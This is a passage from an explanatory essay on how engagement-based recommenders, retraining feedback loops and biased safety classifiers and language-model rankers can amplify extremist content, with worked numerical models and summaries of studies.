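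Meta replied, "Any suggestion that we deliberately amplify harmful content for financial gain is wrong." The study does not contradict that denial, because a ranker can amplify outrage without anyone intending it. Ruofan Ding, who helped build TikTok's recommender until 2024, told the BBC that to its engineers "all the content is just an ID". They relied on safety teams to remove harmful posts. TikTok called the whistleblowers' claims fabricated.

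### How creators adapt to the target

People who want an audience also adapt their posts to what the ranker promotes. Hagey and Horwitz report that one Polish party told Facebook the 2018 change had led it to go from an even split of positive and negative posts to 80% negative. Parties in Spain had found that harsh attacks on opponents drew the most engagement.

Individual creators reason in the same way. In interviews for *The Pin of Shame* (2025), some described pinning an abusive comment to the top of their own post, partly in the hope that the argument would lead the algorithm to promote the post. *Reply, Delete, or Ignore?* (2026) cites earlier research on creators who make clickbait or conspiracy-themed posts because they believe the algorithm favours provocation. Even if these beliefs are wrong, they can change what people post.

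Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier (2024), in *Clickbait vs. Quality*, turned this adaptation into a formal game. Each creator makes one post and chooses how much quality, q, and how many cheap tricks, g, to put into it. In their Twitter example the tricks are offensive or sensational wording, and

engagement = q + g

creator's cost = q + γg

viewer's benefit = q − g/t + α

Here γ < 1 is the cost of tricks relative to quality, t is the viewer's tolerance of tricks, and α is the benefit of a post with neither quality nor tricks. A viewer leaves if her benefit is negative, so the platform recommends the post with the highest engagement among those she would accept. The creator of that post earns 1.

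In one example, each unit of tricks costs the creator γ = 0.1, the viewer's tolerance for tricks is t = 2, and her baseline benefit from a post is α = 1. A post with quality q = 0.5 and tricks g = 3 then has an engagement of 3.5, costs 0.8 to make and gives the viewer zero benefit. Reaching the same engagement through quality alone would cost 3.5, far more than the creator could earn. So creators add tricks until the viewer is about to leave, and only enough quality to keep her. In the model, posts with more tricks therefore tend to have more quality too, like a well-researched article under an inflammatory headline. Immorlica and colleagues prove that, for some settings of the model, viewers end up worse off than if the platform had chosen at random among acceptable posts.

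Creators make the most offensive posts for viewers with a high tolerance. If a viewer's tolerance t is 10, a creator can publish a post with offensiveness g = 9 and no quality at a cost of 0.9, and the viewer will still accept it. A viewer with t = 2 would get a benefit of −3.5 from the same post, so the platform would not recommend it to her. The model treats offensiveness as something viewers put up with, so it probably understates the incentive to make extremist posts for people who want them.

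Chandio and Nithyanand (2026), in *Examining the Role of YouTube Production and Consumption Dynamics*, surveyed 1,100 American adults twice, a year apart, about their willingness to support illegal or violent action for their views, and obtained their YouTube histories. They compared 52 people who had become markedly more extreme with 286 whose views had stayed about the same. The channels particularly popular with the first group used 39.8% more angry language. Changes in what channels produced mostly came before changes in what people watched, but in the first group, the anger in what channels produced and the anger in what people watched influenced each other.

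That fits a cycle in which angry audiences and angry channels encourage each other, but it is weak evidence about the ranker, since people also find videos through searches and subscriptions. Across everything they watched, the more extreme group encountered only 6.8% more angry language than the others, and their exposure fell during the year.

### What cheap AI-generated posts add

Generative AI reduces the effort that tricks take, and in the model this can raise the quality of what people see. No creator will put more than 1 unit of effort into a post, and effort put into tricks leaves less for quality. With the numbers above, the highest quality a creator can reach is about 0.67 when γ is 0.1, and 1 when tricks take no effort.

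The model also limits each creator to one post, whereas someone using AI can make many. Suppose one clip in a hundred finds a large audience. Someone who films one clip a week will wait about two years for a success, on average. Someone who generates 100 different clips a week has a 63% chance of at least one success each week, if the clips succeed or fail independently. They can then make more clips like the one that worked. This can happen even if the ranker doesn't favour AI-generated posts, as long as it picks out the few that draw strong reactions.

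A November 2026 report by the Nexus Project, a group that researches antisemitism, described something like this on Instagram. The group opened new accounts and searched for terms related to Jewish people, according to *Instagram's Algorithm Is Promoting Antisemitic Content, Report Finds* (Harrison Dupré, 2026). On one account, the first result for "synagogue" was a post with over a million views that showed an AI-generated rabbi welcoming the Antichrist. After less than an hour of watching antisemitic Reels, nearly the whole feed was antisemitic. Some accounts posting such content sold supplements, e-books and courses, so their owners could profit from the attention whether or not they believed the message.

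The researchers deliberately searched for and watched this material, so their test shows how Instagram responds to apparent interest in it, not what an ordinary new user would see. The test also does not separate the effects of cheap AI from those of Meta's looser moderation since January 2025. Meta said the report contained factual inaccuracies and that the prevalence of hateful conduct on its platforms had stayed consistent since 2025.

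AI also makes it easy to produce harmless videos, such as clips of kittens. If the supply of these grows as fast as the supply of extremist clips, the extremist share of anyone's feed need not increase.

### When the same target favours harmless posts

Most people don't react to extreme content in ways that raise its score. An accurate ranker that maximised engagement would therefore show most people other content, such as cooking clips.

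Penalties for negative reactions can also lower the scores of extreme posts. Under X's August 2026 weights, likes and replies alone would give the photo of the church roof a score of 0.075 for Clara and the post about refugees 0.115. But a one-in-5,000 chance that she will report the post about refugees lowers its score to about 0.068, below the photo. A sympathiser would be much less likely to report it, so the penalty protects him less.

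When D'Ignazi and colleagues ranked articles by clicks alone, centrist articles rose to the top, with an average position of 2.4 out of ten. Centrist readers' choices did not change significantly under the other ranking. In the Twitter audit, readers felt somewhat happier as well as angrier after the ranked tweets, so the ranker was also selecting tweets they enjoyed. Milli and colleagues cite a separate experiment in which moving hostile posts down people's Twitter feeds did not reduce how much they liked and shared, which suggests that platforms can show much less hostility without losing likes and shares.

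In written answers to the US Senate, Meta (2023) denied that it aims to show people the most provocative content. It reported that hate speech made up about two in every 10,000 views on Facebook and Instagram in the third quarter of 2022, and that none of the most-viewed posts on Facebook in the United States that quarter broke its rules. These figures make it unlikely that a typical user's feed was full of hate speech. But they reflect Meta's removals and demotions, and they exclude borderline posts, where Zuckerberg had said engagement rises.

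## How retraining on its own output makes a small bias grow

A ranker trained once on a skewed log would keep making the same mistakes until someone replaced it. But platforms retrain their rankers often, and each new log records how people reacted to the previous version's choices. Engineers call this cycle a feedback loop. For an extremist clip it runs like this:

1. The ranker shows the clip to 1,000 people, mostly people whose histories resemble those of its fans.
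2. Some of them react.
3. The platform logs the showings and the reactions.
4. Engineers retrain the ranker on the log.
5. The new ranker chooses who sees the clip next, and the cycle starts again.

An error can grow or shrink with each retraining. A log drawn mostly from fans overstates the clip's appeal, so the new ranker may show it more widely. If the clip then reaches people who dislike it, they scroll past, and the next retraining lowers the estimate of its appeal. In *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases*, Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023) simulated a recommender that began by underestimating one group's interest in a video by 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. As it recorded what those users clicked, the underestimate shrank to about zero over 50,000 steps.

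### The model's data and the users' tastes

Either of two feedback loops can raise the share of extremist clips in a feed. In what Pagan and colleagues call the "ML model" loop, people's tastes stay the same, but the ranker's estimate of them goes wrong because each log reflects what the last version showed. In what they call the "individual" loop, watching the clips changes what people want, so the share can rise even if the ranker's estimate is right every time.

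The remedy depends on which loop is operating. A less biased log would correct a mistaken estimate, but if the feed had helped to create a taste, the log would record that taste accurately without changing it.

A platform could distinguish a fault in the model's data from a change in its users by showing a fixed set of clips to a few randomly chosen users every month, whatever the ranker predicts for them. If 2% of these users engage each month while the ranker shows more and more clips of this kind, the fault is probably in the data. If the rate climbs from 2% to 4%, either tastes have changed or different people are using the platform, and following the same individuals would show which. To find out whether the feed, rather than the news, changed their tastes, the platform would also need to compare them with similar people whose feeds contained fewer of these clips.

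Stopping the retraining is not a fully reliable test of its effect, because a ranker with frozen weights still takes each user's latest history as an input. Its recommendations will keep adjusting to what its earlier recommendations led users to watch.

The audience's make-up can also shift. In another of Pagan and colleagues' simulations, users who received no recommendation left, and each newcomer was more likely to come from the group that was already larger. The group with less interest in the video fell from 504 of 1,000 users to 89 after 10,000 steps. If people who dislike extremist clips leave a platform in the same way, enthusiasts will make up a larger part of the platform's log, even though nobody's opinion has changed.

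### A model with a threshold at 1

Suppose a platform divides next month's showings between kinds of clip in proportion to the engagements each kind collected this month. Out of a million showings this month, 1,000 (0.1%) are of harmful clips. People engage with 8.8% of those and with 8% of everything else, so the harmful clips collect 88 engagements and the rest collect 79,920. Next month the odds of showing a harmful clip (harmful showings divided by all others) will be 88/79,920, which is 1.1 times this month's odds.

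If both rates hold, every retraining multiplies the odds by the same number, r:

odds after n rounds = starting odds × rⁿ

With r = 1.1, the harmful share is about 1% after 24 rounds, or two years of monthly retraining. If the platform demotes harmful clips by multiplying their allocation by 0.9 in every round, the combined factor is 1.1 × 0.9 = 0.99, so the share shrinks.

| Harmful share of showings | Start | Round 24 | Round 48 | Round 72 |
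|---|---|---|---|---|
| r = 1.1 | 0.1% | 0.98% | 8.9% | 49% |
| r = 1.1 with a demotion factor of 0.9 | 0.1% | 0.08% | 0.06% | 0.05% |
| r starts near 1.1 and falls as the share rises | 0.1% | 0.70% | 1.7% | 2.0% |

If the product is above 1, the share grows, however small it is at first, and if the product is below 1, the share shrinks. A slightly weaker demotion factor of 0.92 gives a product of 1.012, so the share would still rise by a third over two years. The demotion also has to apply in every round. If moderators removed a tenth of the harmful showings once and then stopped, they would set the growth back by about a month.

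In this model, r depends on the logged engagement rate. A minority of fans can inflate that rate, so r can exceed 1 for material that most people don't want.

The third row of the table adds saturation. Once the harmful clips have reached their fans, additional showings go to people who are less interested. In the example, the engagement rate on harmful clips drops by 0.4 percentage points for each percentage point that their share rises. When the share reaches 2%, the rate has fallen to 8%, the same as for other clips, so r is 1 and growth stops. If the share went above 2%, r would drop below 1 and the share would fall back. Pagan and colleagues note that saturation can stabilise a loop that would otherwise reinforce itself without limit.

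A stable share can still be too high, since 2% is twenty times the starting share. With saturation, even a weak demotion is worthwhile. A demotion factor of 0.95 is too weak to stop the early growth, but it lowers the final share from 2% to about 0.95%.

Users can also be on different sides of the threshold. Suppose everyone starts at 0.1%, with r at 1.1 for one user in a hundred and 0.95 for the rest. After 24 rounds, the small group sees nearly ten times its original share, while the platform's average has fallen from 0.1% to about 0.04%. A team watching only the average would conclude that things were improving.

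Real rankers sort clips by each person's predicted reactions, rather than dividing showings in proportion to past engagements. If those predictions are already accurate and tastes are steady, another retraining on the same kind of data changes nothing, so r is 1, though the harmful share may be high. For r to stay above 1, something has to renew the error in each round, such as a fresh log drawn mostly from fans. When engineers retrain daily on several months of records, each day's reactions are a small part of the data, so one retraining moves the odds far less than in the monthly example.

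### When watching changes what people want

*Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019) is the best-known mathematical treatment of runaway narrowing. It covers the loop in which recommendations change a user's tastes, which then shape later recommendations. In the paper, μ_t is a user's interest in an item, or a category of items, at step t. That interest is weakly degenerate if it is certain to move past any given limit, even if it later returns, and strongly degenerate if it eventually stays past any given limit.

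In their simplest case,

μ_{t+1} = (1 + k) μ_t + b

Here k is how strongly current interest affects its own growth, and b is a constant amount added at each step. The factor 1 + k works much as r did above. Interest moves away from its balance point, −b/k, exponentially if k is greater than 0, and settles there if k is between −2 and 0. With b = 0 and a starting interest of 1, interest after 24 steps is 9.8 at k = 0.1 and 0.08 at k = −0.1.

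The general result allows for random changes in interest. Roughly, weak degeneracy follows if interest can always rise further when it is above some level and fall further when it is below that level. Strong degeneracy also requires that each change be limited in size, and that the average change be at least some fixed amount upwards when interest is very high and downwards when it is very low.

Jiang and colleagues describe their conditions as mild, but I think the last one is demanding for people because it rules out boredom. Someone who has watched 500 clips on a theme must still, on average, become more interested with the next. The theorems also assume that the recommender shows the item infinitely often, so they establish where such a process ends up, but we can infer little from them about a month of scrolling.

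Their findings about speed are more useful to a platform. In simulations with 100 items, five recommendations at a time and 5,000 steps, a recommender given the user's exact interests narrowed them faster than two standard algorithms that learned them by trial and error. Random recommendations were slowest, but they still pushed interests away from where they started. So better prediction, which helps with the loop through data, can speed up the loop through tastes. Adding a little random noise to the recommender with exact knowledge sped up the narrowing, because the noise turned up items that reinforced interest even faster. Larger amounts of noise slowed the narrowing.

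Jiang and colleagues recommend continuous random exploration and a growing pool of items, so that no item has to be shown repeatedly. Video platforms already have a steady supply of new clips. But if a viewer is interested in a category, such as clips about an immigrant "invasion", new uploads in that category will reinforce the interest as much as old ones.

De Pasquale and colleagues, in their control-theory treatment of 2026, use a rule in which opinions can't grow without limit. A user's opinion x lies between 0 and 1, and after each recommendation with stance s it becomes

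x_{t+1} = (1 − α) x_t + α s

where α is the strength of the influence. The recommender shows content with stance 1 to anyone above 0.5 and stance 0 to everyone else. Take two users at 0.52 and 0.48, with α = 0.1. After 24 steps they are at about 0.96 and 0.04. A difference too small to notice has put them at opposite ends of the scale, even though the recommender treated both by the same rule.

If the recommender instead picks a stance at random a fifth of the time, the pull towards the ends weakens, and a user who stays above 0.5 drifts towards an average of 0.9 instead of 1. In De Pasquale and colleagues' simulation of 100 users over 30 steps, more random content reduced both polarization and engagement. They assumed that people engage more with content they agree with, but acknowledge that real users sometimes engage with content because it offends them.

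A fixed demotion can become too weak when conditions change. A factor of 0.9 is enough when r is 1.1, because their product is 0.99, but if an election raises r to 1.15, the product becomes 1.035 and the share grows again. A controller instead measures the gap between the actual level and a target, and adjusts the scores in proportion to that gap. De Pasquale and colleagues describe one that boosts groups of items whose exposure has fallen below a minimum. The same method could keep harmful content below a maximum, provided the platform can measure that content accurately.

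*Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) models users who deliberately reject some recommendations to limit how far their opinions drift. In the model, recommended content directly affects a user's opinion only if the user consumes it. Under some conditions, these users manage their drift better than passive ones.

### What recent simulations found

Davidson and Ye (2025), in *Modelling the Closed Loop Dynamics Between a Social Media Recommender System*, simulated an endless video feed with 500 users over 1,000 steps. Opinions ranged from −1 to 1, and the recommender chose among 21 stances based on each user's likes and watch time and on what was popular with all users. They ran each setting 50 times and measured radicalisation as the average squared opinion, which rises as users move away from neutral.

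When the recommender strongly favoured whatever had worked before, radicalisation in a population that started out mostly neutral rose by about 69%. This corresponds to an increase in the typical distance from neutral (the root mean square) from about 0.38 to 0.49. A population that began polarised, with a typical distance of 0.52, became slightly less polarised. This looks more like saturation than runaway growth, which is likely in this model because users keep some attachment to their original opinions.

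Much of the outward movement also follows from the assumption that extreme videos on a user's own side hold attention best. A user with an opinion of 0.5, for example, watches about 92% of a video with stance 1 but 62% of one with stance 0.2. Because longer watching means more influence, these extreme videos also persuade best. Davidson and Ye based the watch-time assumption on an earlier model's finding, and a platform could check it against its own records.

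Popularity had the opposite effect. In one run, a nearly neutral video with stance 0.1 went viral after about 800 steps, and opinions gathered between 0.1 and 0.2. If an extreme video had gone viral instead, the same mechanism might have spread its stance.

Simulations based on real purchases and listening records show that a recommender can broaden what each person consumes while concentrating overall consumption on fewer items. For example, ten shoppers might each buy nine units of a personal favourite and one packet of coffee. If, after a few recommendations, each buys five of the favourite and five packets of coffee, every basket is more balanced, but coffee's share of all sales rises from 10% to 50%.

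Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2025), in *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops*, found this pattern with purchase histories from 2,191 Amazon customers. They simulated two years of shopping, retrained the recommenders on the results, and varied how often customers took a recommendation instead of choosing for themselves. They measured unevenness with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when purchases are spread equally across items and approaches 1 when nearly all purchases are of one item. When customers always took recommendations, unevenness within each person's purchases was 11% to 35% lower than when they never did, depending on the algorithm. Collective diversity was also lower, by up to 28%.

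The choice of algorithm mattered a great deal. LightGCN ended up recommending only the 20 most popular items and raised the similarity between customers by 110%. NeuMF lowered that similarity by 33% and left collective diversity roughly unchanged.

A follow-up study, *The Diversity Paradox Revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026), found a more mixed result for individuals. It tested eight algorithms on Amazon purchases and on listening records from the music service Last.fm, again with monthly retraining. After two simulated years, people who relied more on recommendations mostly had more varied consumption than those who relied on them less. But with reliance held constant, individual diversity fell month after month with every algorithm.

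Barlacchi and colleagues attribute this decline to the feedback loop. The recommender can't account for all of it, though, because individual diversity fell at every level of reliance on recommendations they tested, including zero. Simulated customers who ignored recommendations still drew 40% of their options from things they often bought, which would narrow their purchases anyway.

In the same simulations, collective concentration on Amazon rose with reliance on recommendations. For one algorithm, SpectralCF, the Gini coefficient was 0.71 with no reliance and 0.95 with full reliance. The changes were much smaller on Last.fm. On both, the growth in concentration slowed over time, as in the saturation example.

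None of these figures concerns extremist content. If they carry over to video feeds, concentration on popular items would mostly push extremist clips out of view, because few people watch them. The fall in individual diversity is more worrying for someone who already watches such clips, since a feed can narrow to extremism as easily as to a harmless topic. The Gini coefficient would be the same in both cases, so a platform needs to measure which topics a feed has narrowed to as well as how much it has narrowed.

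*Datasets for Navigating Sensitive Topics in Recommendation Systems* (2025) compared algorithms offline on material with content warnings, such as gore. The personalised algorithms recommended a smaller share of sensitive items than users' own histories contained. Recommending the most popular items amplified such material most in one dataset, while recommending at random amplified it most in another. The lower share under personalised algorithms gives some reassurance about a single round, but the test involved no repeated retraining, so it can't show whether the reduction would last.

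### The amplification paradox

Automated test accounts that followed YouTube's recommendations encountered more and more partisan or conspiratorial videos, but studies of real people's browsing found that recommendations were not the main route to extreme videos. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues called this mismatch the "amplification paradox". Their simulation, described earlier, reproduces both findings with one recommender. The share of far-left and far-right items grew for simulated users who picked blindly, but not for those who picked according to their tastes.

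This happens because the recommender matches users with similar histories. A user who accepts anything builds up a history containing some niche items, so the system matches them with the few people who regularly consume such items. Most people with real preferences skip niche items when the system offers them, so their histories never resemble the enthusiasts' histories. The effect occurs because the items are niche rather than extreme, and it would also occur with videos on Japanese carpentry. People who do want extreme items may find too few in their recommendations and turn to subscriptions or other websites, which would fit the browsing studies.

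The effect on blind users is modest. Far-right items made up 12.5% of the catalogue. For users who started with one such item, the far-right share of recommendations began close to the 12.5% that a random draw would give and ended at 17%, about a third higher.

The simulation by Horta Ribeiro and colleagues doesn't show what happens when a large part of the audience accepts whatever plays next and the recommender learns from them for many rounds. Before measuring anything, the researchers filled the log with choices that users had made according to their preferences. They then tested users one at a time, temporarily erasing each user's earlier record, so even the blind users received recommendations based on other people's genuine tastes.

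Preferences also stay fixed, so the feedback loop in which recommendations change people's tastes can't occur. The study counts a topic as amplified when people consume more of it than they would choose from the whole catalogue based on their preferences. If a feed led someone to like far-right videos, the extra viewing would stop counting as amplification by this measure once the new preference had formed.

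### What a simulation can establish

Researchers can simulate years of a feedback loop and change one assumption at a time, without exposing anyone to extremist videos. They can use simulations to prove that a mechanism is sufficient to produce a pattern. A single counterexample, such as Horta Ribeiro and colleagues' model, is also enough to refute the claim that if a recommender leads test accounts that blindly follow its suggestions to extremes, it must do the same to real people.

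But the results depend heavily on how the simulated users behave. Davidson and Ye's neutral users became more extreme, while Horta Ribeiro and colleagues' users consumed less extreme content than they would have chosen alone. Users' opinions changed with every video in the first simulation and never changed in the second, so comparing the two results is little help in judging which outcome occurs on a real platform.

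Differences in measurement make such results even harder to reconcile. In *T-RECS*, Lucherini, Winecoff and colleagues (2021) surveyed 15 simulation studies of recommenders and similar systems and found that each study of filter bubbles used its own definition and metrics. Researchers wrote separate software for 12 of the 15, so differences in results could also come from the code. Lucherini and colleagues built a shared simulation tool to reduce these problems.

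Shared software can't supply the missing numbers, however. Whether r is 1.1 or 0.99 for a given group of users depends on how quickly they tire of a subject, how many of them scroll past, and how much of each new log comes from enthusiasts. The platform can estimate all three from its own records and run the simulation with those estimates. With a gap this small, plausible estimates could easily put r on either side of the threshold. In that case, the team can't use the simulation to predict whether harmful content will spread and will have to measure its share after each retraining.

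## Bias inherited by safety classifiers and language-model rankers

A platform can only demote or count harmful clips it has identified, and there are far too many uploads for people to check. Platforms therefore use classifiers, models that estimate how likely an item is to belong to a category such as hate speech. Classifiers learn from examples people have labelled, so they can be biased even if the behaviour log is perfect. Some companies also use language models to describe or rank posts, and these carry biases from their training text.

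### From labelled examples to a threshold

Suppose reviewers follow written guidelines to label 50,000 videos as extremist or not. Engineers train a classifier on these videos, and it gives every new upload a score between 0 and 1. The team then chooses a threshold for each action. It might remove videos above 0.98, exclude those above 0.9 from recommendations (followers can still find them on the author's page), and demote those above 0.7.

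The video from the first section, in which a man calls immigrants an occupying force and tells residents to "get ready", might score 0.75, and the platform would then demote it. If the labelled examples included few veiled threats, the same video might score 0.3 and reach the ranker without a penalty, as a cooking clip would.

X's public code includes a separate service, Grox, with classifiers for spam, post categories and policy violations. X's last visibility check drops posts identified as spam, violence or gore. According to the newsletter Machine Learning At Scale, Grox also transcribes the speech in videos, so the system can check speech as well as images.

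### Why most flagged items can be harmless

Suppose 0.1% of a million uploads are harmful. A classifier flags 90% of the harmful items (its recall) and 1% of the harmless ones (its false-positive rate).

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Harmless | 9,990 | 989,010 | 999,000 |
| All | 10,890 | 989,110 | 1,000,000 |

Only 900 of the 10,890 flagged items, or about 8%, are harmful. This share is called precision. With prevalence π (here the share of uploads that are harmful), recall R and false-positive rate F,

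precision = πR / (πR + (1 − π)F)

If about 1 item in 1,000 is harmful, a classifier that catches 90% of harmful items and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones will flag more harmless items than harmful ones. For half of the flagged items to be harmful at the same recall, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.09%.

A classifier with 8% precision can still be useful. If the platform kept all flagged items out of recommendations, the harmful share of the remaining pool would fall from 0.1% to 0.01%. Deleting the flagged items would remove 11 harmless uploads for every harmful one, but a mild demotion would do little harm to most people whose harmless uploads were flagged. This is why platforms often use a lower threshold for demotion than for removal.

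In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026), Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues had native speakers label 540,000 tweets posted on one day in September 2022, shortly before Elon Musk bought Twitter. By Twitter's own definition, 0.29% of the tweets were hateful and 0.025% were violent hate speech. With the recall and false-positive rate in the example, precision would be about 21% for hate speech and 2% for violent hate speech.

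Tonneau and colleagues tested classifiers in eight languages and found no threshold that gave both high precision and high recall in any of them. GPT-5.1, a general language model from OpenAI, found most of the hate only by also flagging a lot of harmless material. Among the 0.5% of tweets with the highest scores, 38% were merely offensive, with swearing or aggression but no attack on a protected group.

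The scores were better for choosing which tweets people should review. About half of the hateful tweets had scores in the top 3.2%, so reviewers who started with those would find hate much faster than if they read tweets at random. Twitter's own systems could also use signals that these text classifiers lacked, such as an account's history.

Even so, 80% of the hateful tweets were still online five months later. After adjusting for other differences, Tonneau and colleagues found that Twitter was no more likely to remove hateful tweets than neutral ones, whereas scams were 29 percentage points more likely to disappear. They also found no sign that Twitter demoted violent hate, but without view counts they had to judge this from engagement in the first ten minutes.

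### When recall differs by language

A classifier with 90% recall in one language and 50% in another misses 100 of every 1,000 harmful uploads in the first language and 500 in the second. Retraining can widen this gap. In the earlier threshold model, the platform demoted every harmful clip, which cut the growth factor from 1.1 to 0.99. If the classifier keeps missing the same kinds of clip, those will continue to multiply by 1.1 each round. After 24 rounds, a harmful share that began at 0.1% would be about 0.17% in the first language and 0.53% in the second.

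Tonneau and colleagues compared languages using average precision, which measures how well a classifier ranks hateful posts above the rest. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one scores roughly the share of posts that are hateful. The best specialised classifier in each language scored 0.31 in French, 0.28 in Spanish, 0.11 in English, 0.08 in Arabic and 0.02 in Turkish. French had an advantage because its sample had three times as many hateful tweets as the English one. But hateful tweets were also common in the Turkish sample, so their frequency can't explain the low Turkish score.

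Differences in staffing add to the gap between languages. Tonneau and colleagues simulated reviewers who checked the tweets that ranked highest on hate score and early engagement combined. With the moderator numbers the company reported in 2023, the simulated reviews prevented a meaningful share of exposure to hate in English, French and German, and almost none in Arabic, Spanish and Portuguese. Spanish had one of the better classifiers, so its result mainly reflects too few reviewers for the volume of tweets.

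Newer models have not closed the gap. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) tested five openly available systems in eleven languages, using hateful statements without slurs or swearing and harmless statements that resemble hate, such as posts that quote an insult to condemn it. The table gives results for two of the newer systems, Qwen3Guard (the 8-billion-parameter version) and PolyGuard.

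| Language | Qwen3Guard: harmless flagged | Qwen3Guard: hate missed | PolyGuard: harmless flagged | PolyGuard: hate missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 26% | 9% | 61% | 1% |
| Polish | 31% | 19% | 64% | 3% |
| Arabic | 29% | 63% | 69% | 16% |
| Hindi in Latin script | 20% | 77% | 57% | 40% |

Qwen3Guard missed 77% of hateful posts in Hindi, but it also flagged a smaller share of harmless posts in Hindi than in any other language. A team that checked only for wrongful flags would therefore conclude that it worked best for Hindi speakers.

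When Qwen3Guard grew from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, the chance that it scored a random hateful statement above a random harmless one rose from 73% to 84% in English. In Hindi it stayed at 54%, barely above the 50% expected from random guessing.

These cases are deliberately difficult, so the error rates on ordinary posts should be much lower. The developers built both systems to check requests to chatbots, not social media posts. Two of the three authors work for Tuteliq, a company that builds safety systems of this kind.

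*Is AI Ready for Multimodal Hate Speech Detection?* (2026) tested Google's Gemini 3 on posts from the Chinese platform Weibo that combined text and images. Every post the model flagged was hateful, but it flagged only 17% of the hateful posts.

Poor coverage can matter most during a conflict. Sabadin and colleagues cite a 2023 Amnesty International report that found Meta's moderation systems failed to detect content targeting Tigrayans during the war in northern Ethiopia, while its recommender amplified that content.

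However, people don't always watch videos in their own language. *Empire Amplifier* (Escher, Yrysov and colleagues, 2026) found that YouTube mainly recommended videos in other languages to test accounts set up to resemble Kyrgyz children, even after the accounts had watched Kyrgyz cartoons. The study was about the survival of the Kyrgyz language and did not measure extremism, but its finding means a platform should check its classifiers on the videos each group of users watches, which may be mostly in another language.

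### Whose harmless posts get flagged

Classifiers also wrongly flag some groups' posts more often than others'. Sap and colleagues (2019), as summarised by Sabadin and colleagues, found that models trained on widely used hate-speech datasets labelled tweets in African American English as offensive up to twice as often as other tweets. Part of the bias came from the people who labelled the examples. They were less likely to call a tweet offensive when researchers told them its likely dialect.

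Slurs that a group has reclaimed cause similar errors. Sabadin and colleagues describe an earlier test of four models, including two commercial moderation services. The models correctly recognised only 18% to 40% of harmless posts in which people used such words about themselves or their friends. They had almost no trouble with ordinary swearing, probably because their training data contained many harmless examples of it.

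The smallest Qwen3Guard model flagged about two thirds of counter-speech posts, which quote or refer to hate in order to oppose it. Tonneau and colleagues found the same kind of mistake among high-scoring tweets. This matters especially for extremism because a teacher who repeats a neo-Nazi slogan to explain why it is false could be recommended less, just like the people who believe it.

If a classifier wrongly flags a video as hate and the platform demotes it, some of the damage can remain because of exposure bias, even after engineers fix the classifier. Lowering the classifier's threshold in a poorly covered language would catch more hate, but it would also wrongly flag more videos. To reduce both kinds of error, the team needs better labelled examples from people who speak the language.

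### How a classifier ages

People adopt new slang and symbols, old terms take on harmless meanings, and events introduce new targets. A classifier trained on last year's examples can miss more harmful posts and flag more harmless ones, even if nobody changes its code. For this reason, Sabadin and colleagues recommend updating test sets on a schedule. They tested each system only once, so their results don't show how quickly classifiers become less accurate.

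Suppose a classifier's recall falls from 90% to 60% over a year while harmful uploads stay at 1,000 a month. By the end of the year, it will flag 600 of them a month instead of 900. A team that counts only correctly flagged items will see that count fall by a third, even though the number of harmful uploads missed each month has risen from 100 to 400.

Retraining doesn't fix this if the new examples have the same gaps. When reviewers mostly label posts that the current classifier has flagged, they rarely see the ones it misses. The next classifier then learns little about those posts, much as a ranker learns little about items it never showed.

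### What language models bring from their training text

Engineers can use a language model in a recommender in two main ways: to turn the text of a new post into its item vector, and to rank a list of posts given in its prompt.

Before a language model is used as a safety classifier or ranker, it learns patterns from a vast body of text during pretraining. Unlike bias in the behaviour log, which reflects how people reacted on the platform, bias from this text reflects what people wrote in many other places. If writers treat political conflict as more important than daily life, the model may rank posts about conflict higher even without engagement data.

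Inverse-propensity weighting can't correct the bias a language model inherits from its training text, because the text doesn't record who had the chance to see what. Retraining the rest of the recommender on a better log won't remove the bias from the language model either. But if engineers leave the language model unchanged, it won't learn from a burst of likes by fans or fake accounts.

A language-model ranker can inherit popularity bias from both its pretraining and the recommendation log. *Neutralizing Popularity Bias in LLM-based Recommendation via Counterfactual Reasoning Guidelines* (2025) explains that a model fine-tuned on recommendation data may pick up popularity bias from the log, while one without fine-tuning still relies on associations with popularity from pretraining. The survey *Trustworthy Recommendation in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that language models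 without fine-tuning often have weaker popularity bias than traditional recommenders, but can also amplify it. *The Mental World of Large Language Models in Recommendation* (2025) found that the bias persisted in its tests.

Weaker popularity bias helps little-known musicians, but it could also help obscure extremists, whom popularity bias mostly keeps out of feeds. The effect would depend on what else the model has learned about their posts.

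In *Polarization by Default*, Pagan, Barrie and colleagues (2026) tested how language models choose among real social media posts. They gave models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google 100 posts at a time from X, Bluesky or Reddit and asked for the best ten. They used six instructions and repeated each combination of model, platform and instruction 100 times. The models received only the text, with no information about the author, the reader or past engagement.

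Under almost every instruction, the models selected posts that were more polarised than the pool. When the instruction was "Rank these posts", the selected posts' average polarisation score was 0.21 higher than the pool's, on a scale from 0 to 1. When the instruction asked for informative posts, it was 0.15 higher. Some of this may reflect subject matter, since the models also favoured news and social issues over posts about daily life.

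Toxicity depended much more on the instruction. When Pagan and colleagues asked for engaging posts, the toxicity score of the selections rose by 0.14 with Anthropic's model, 0.12 with Google's and 0.03 with OpenAI's. When they asked for informative posts, the score fell with all three. A company that uses a language model as a ranker can therefore reduce toxicity by rewording the instruction, although the preference for polarised posts may remain.

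On X, the share of left-leaning authors rose from about 18% of the pool to 27% of the selections, while the share of right-leaning authors fell from 43% to 39%. In the audits of X described earlier, new test accounts saw disproportionately right-leaning posts. Pretraining and the log could therefore push a feed in opposite directions, so a company that combines them would have to measure the result.

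None of this is direct evidence about extremist content, because a polarised post may be an ordinary argument about taxes and a toxic one may be an insult to a referee. Pagan and colleagues note that most earlier studies of language-model recommenders covered news articles or products such as films. Suitable data are also scarce. *Datasets for Navigating Sensitive Topics in Recommendation Systems* (2025) reports no known earlier recommendation dataset with labels for sensitive content, and its own data cover films and fan fiction. A direct test would give a language model a pool of posts that includes known extremist ones and compare its choices with those of a conventional ranker for the same users.

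### What "Grok-based" means at X

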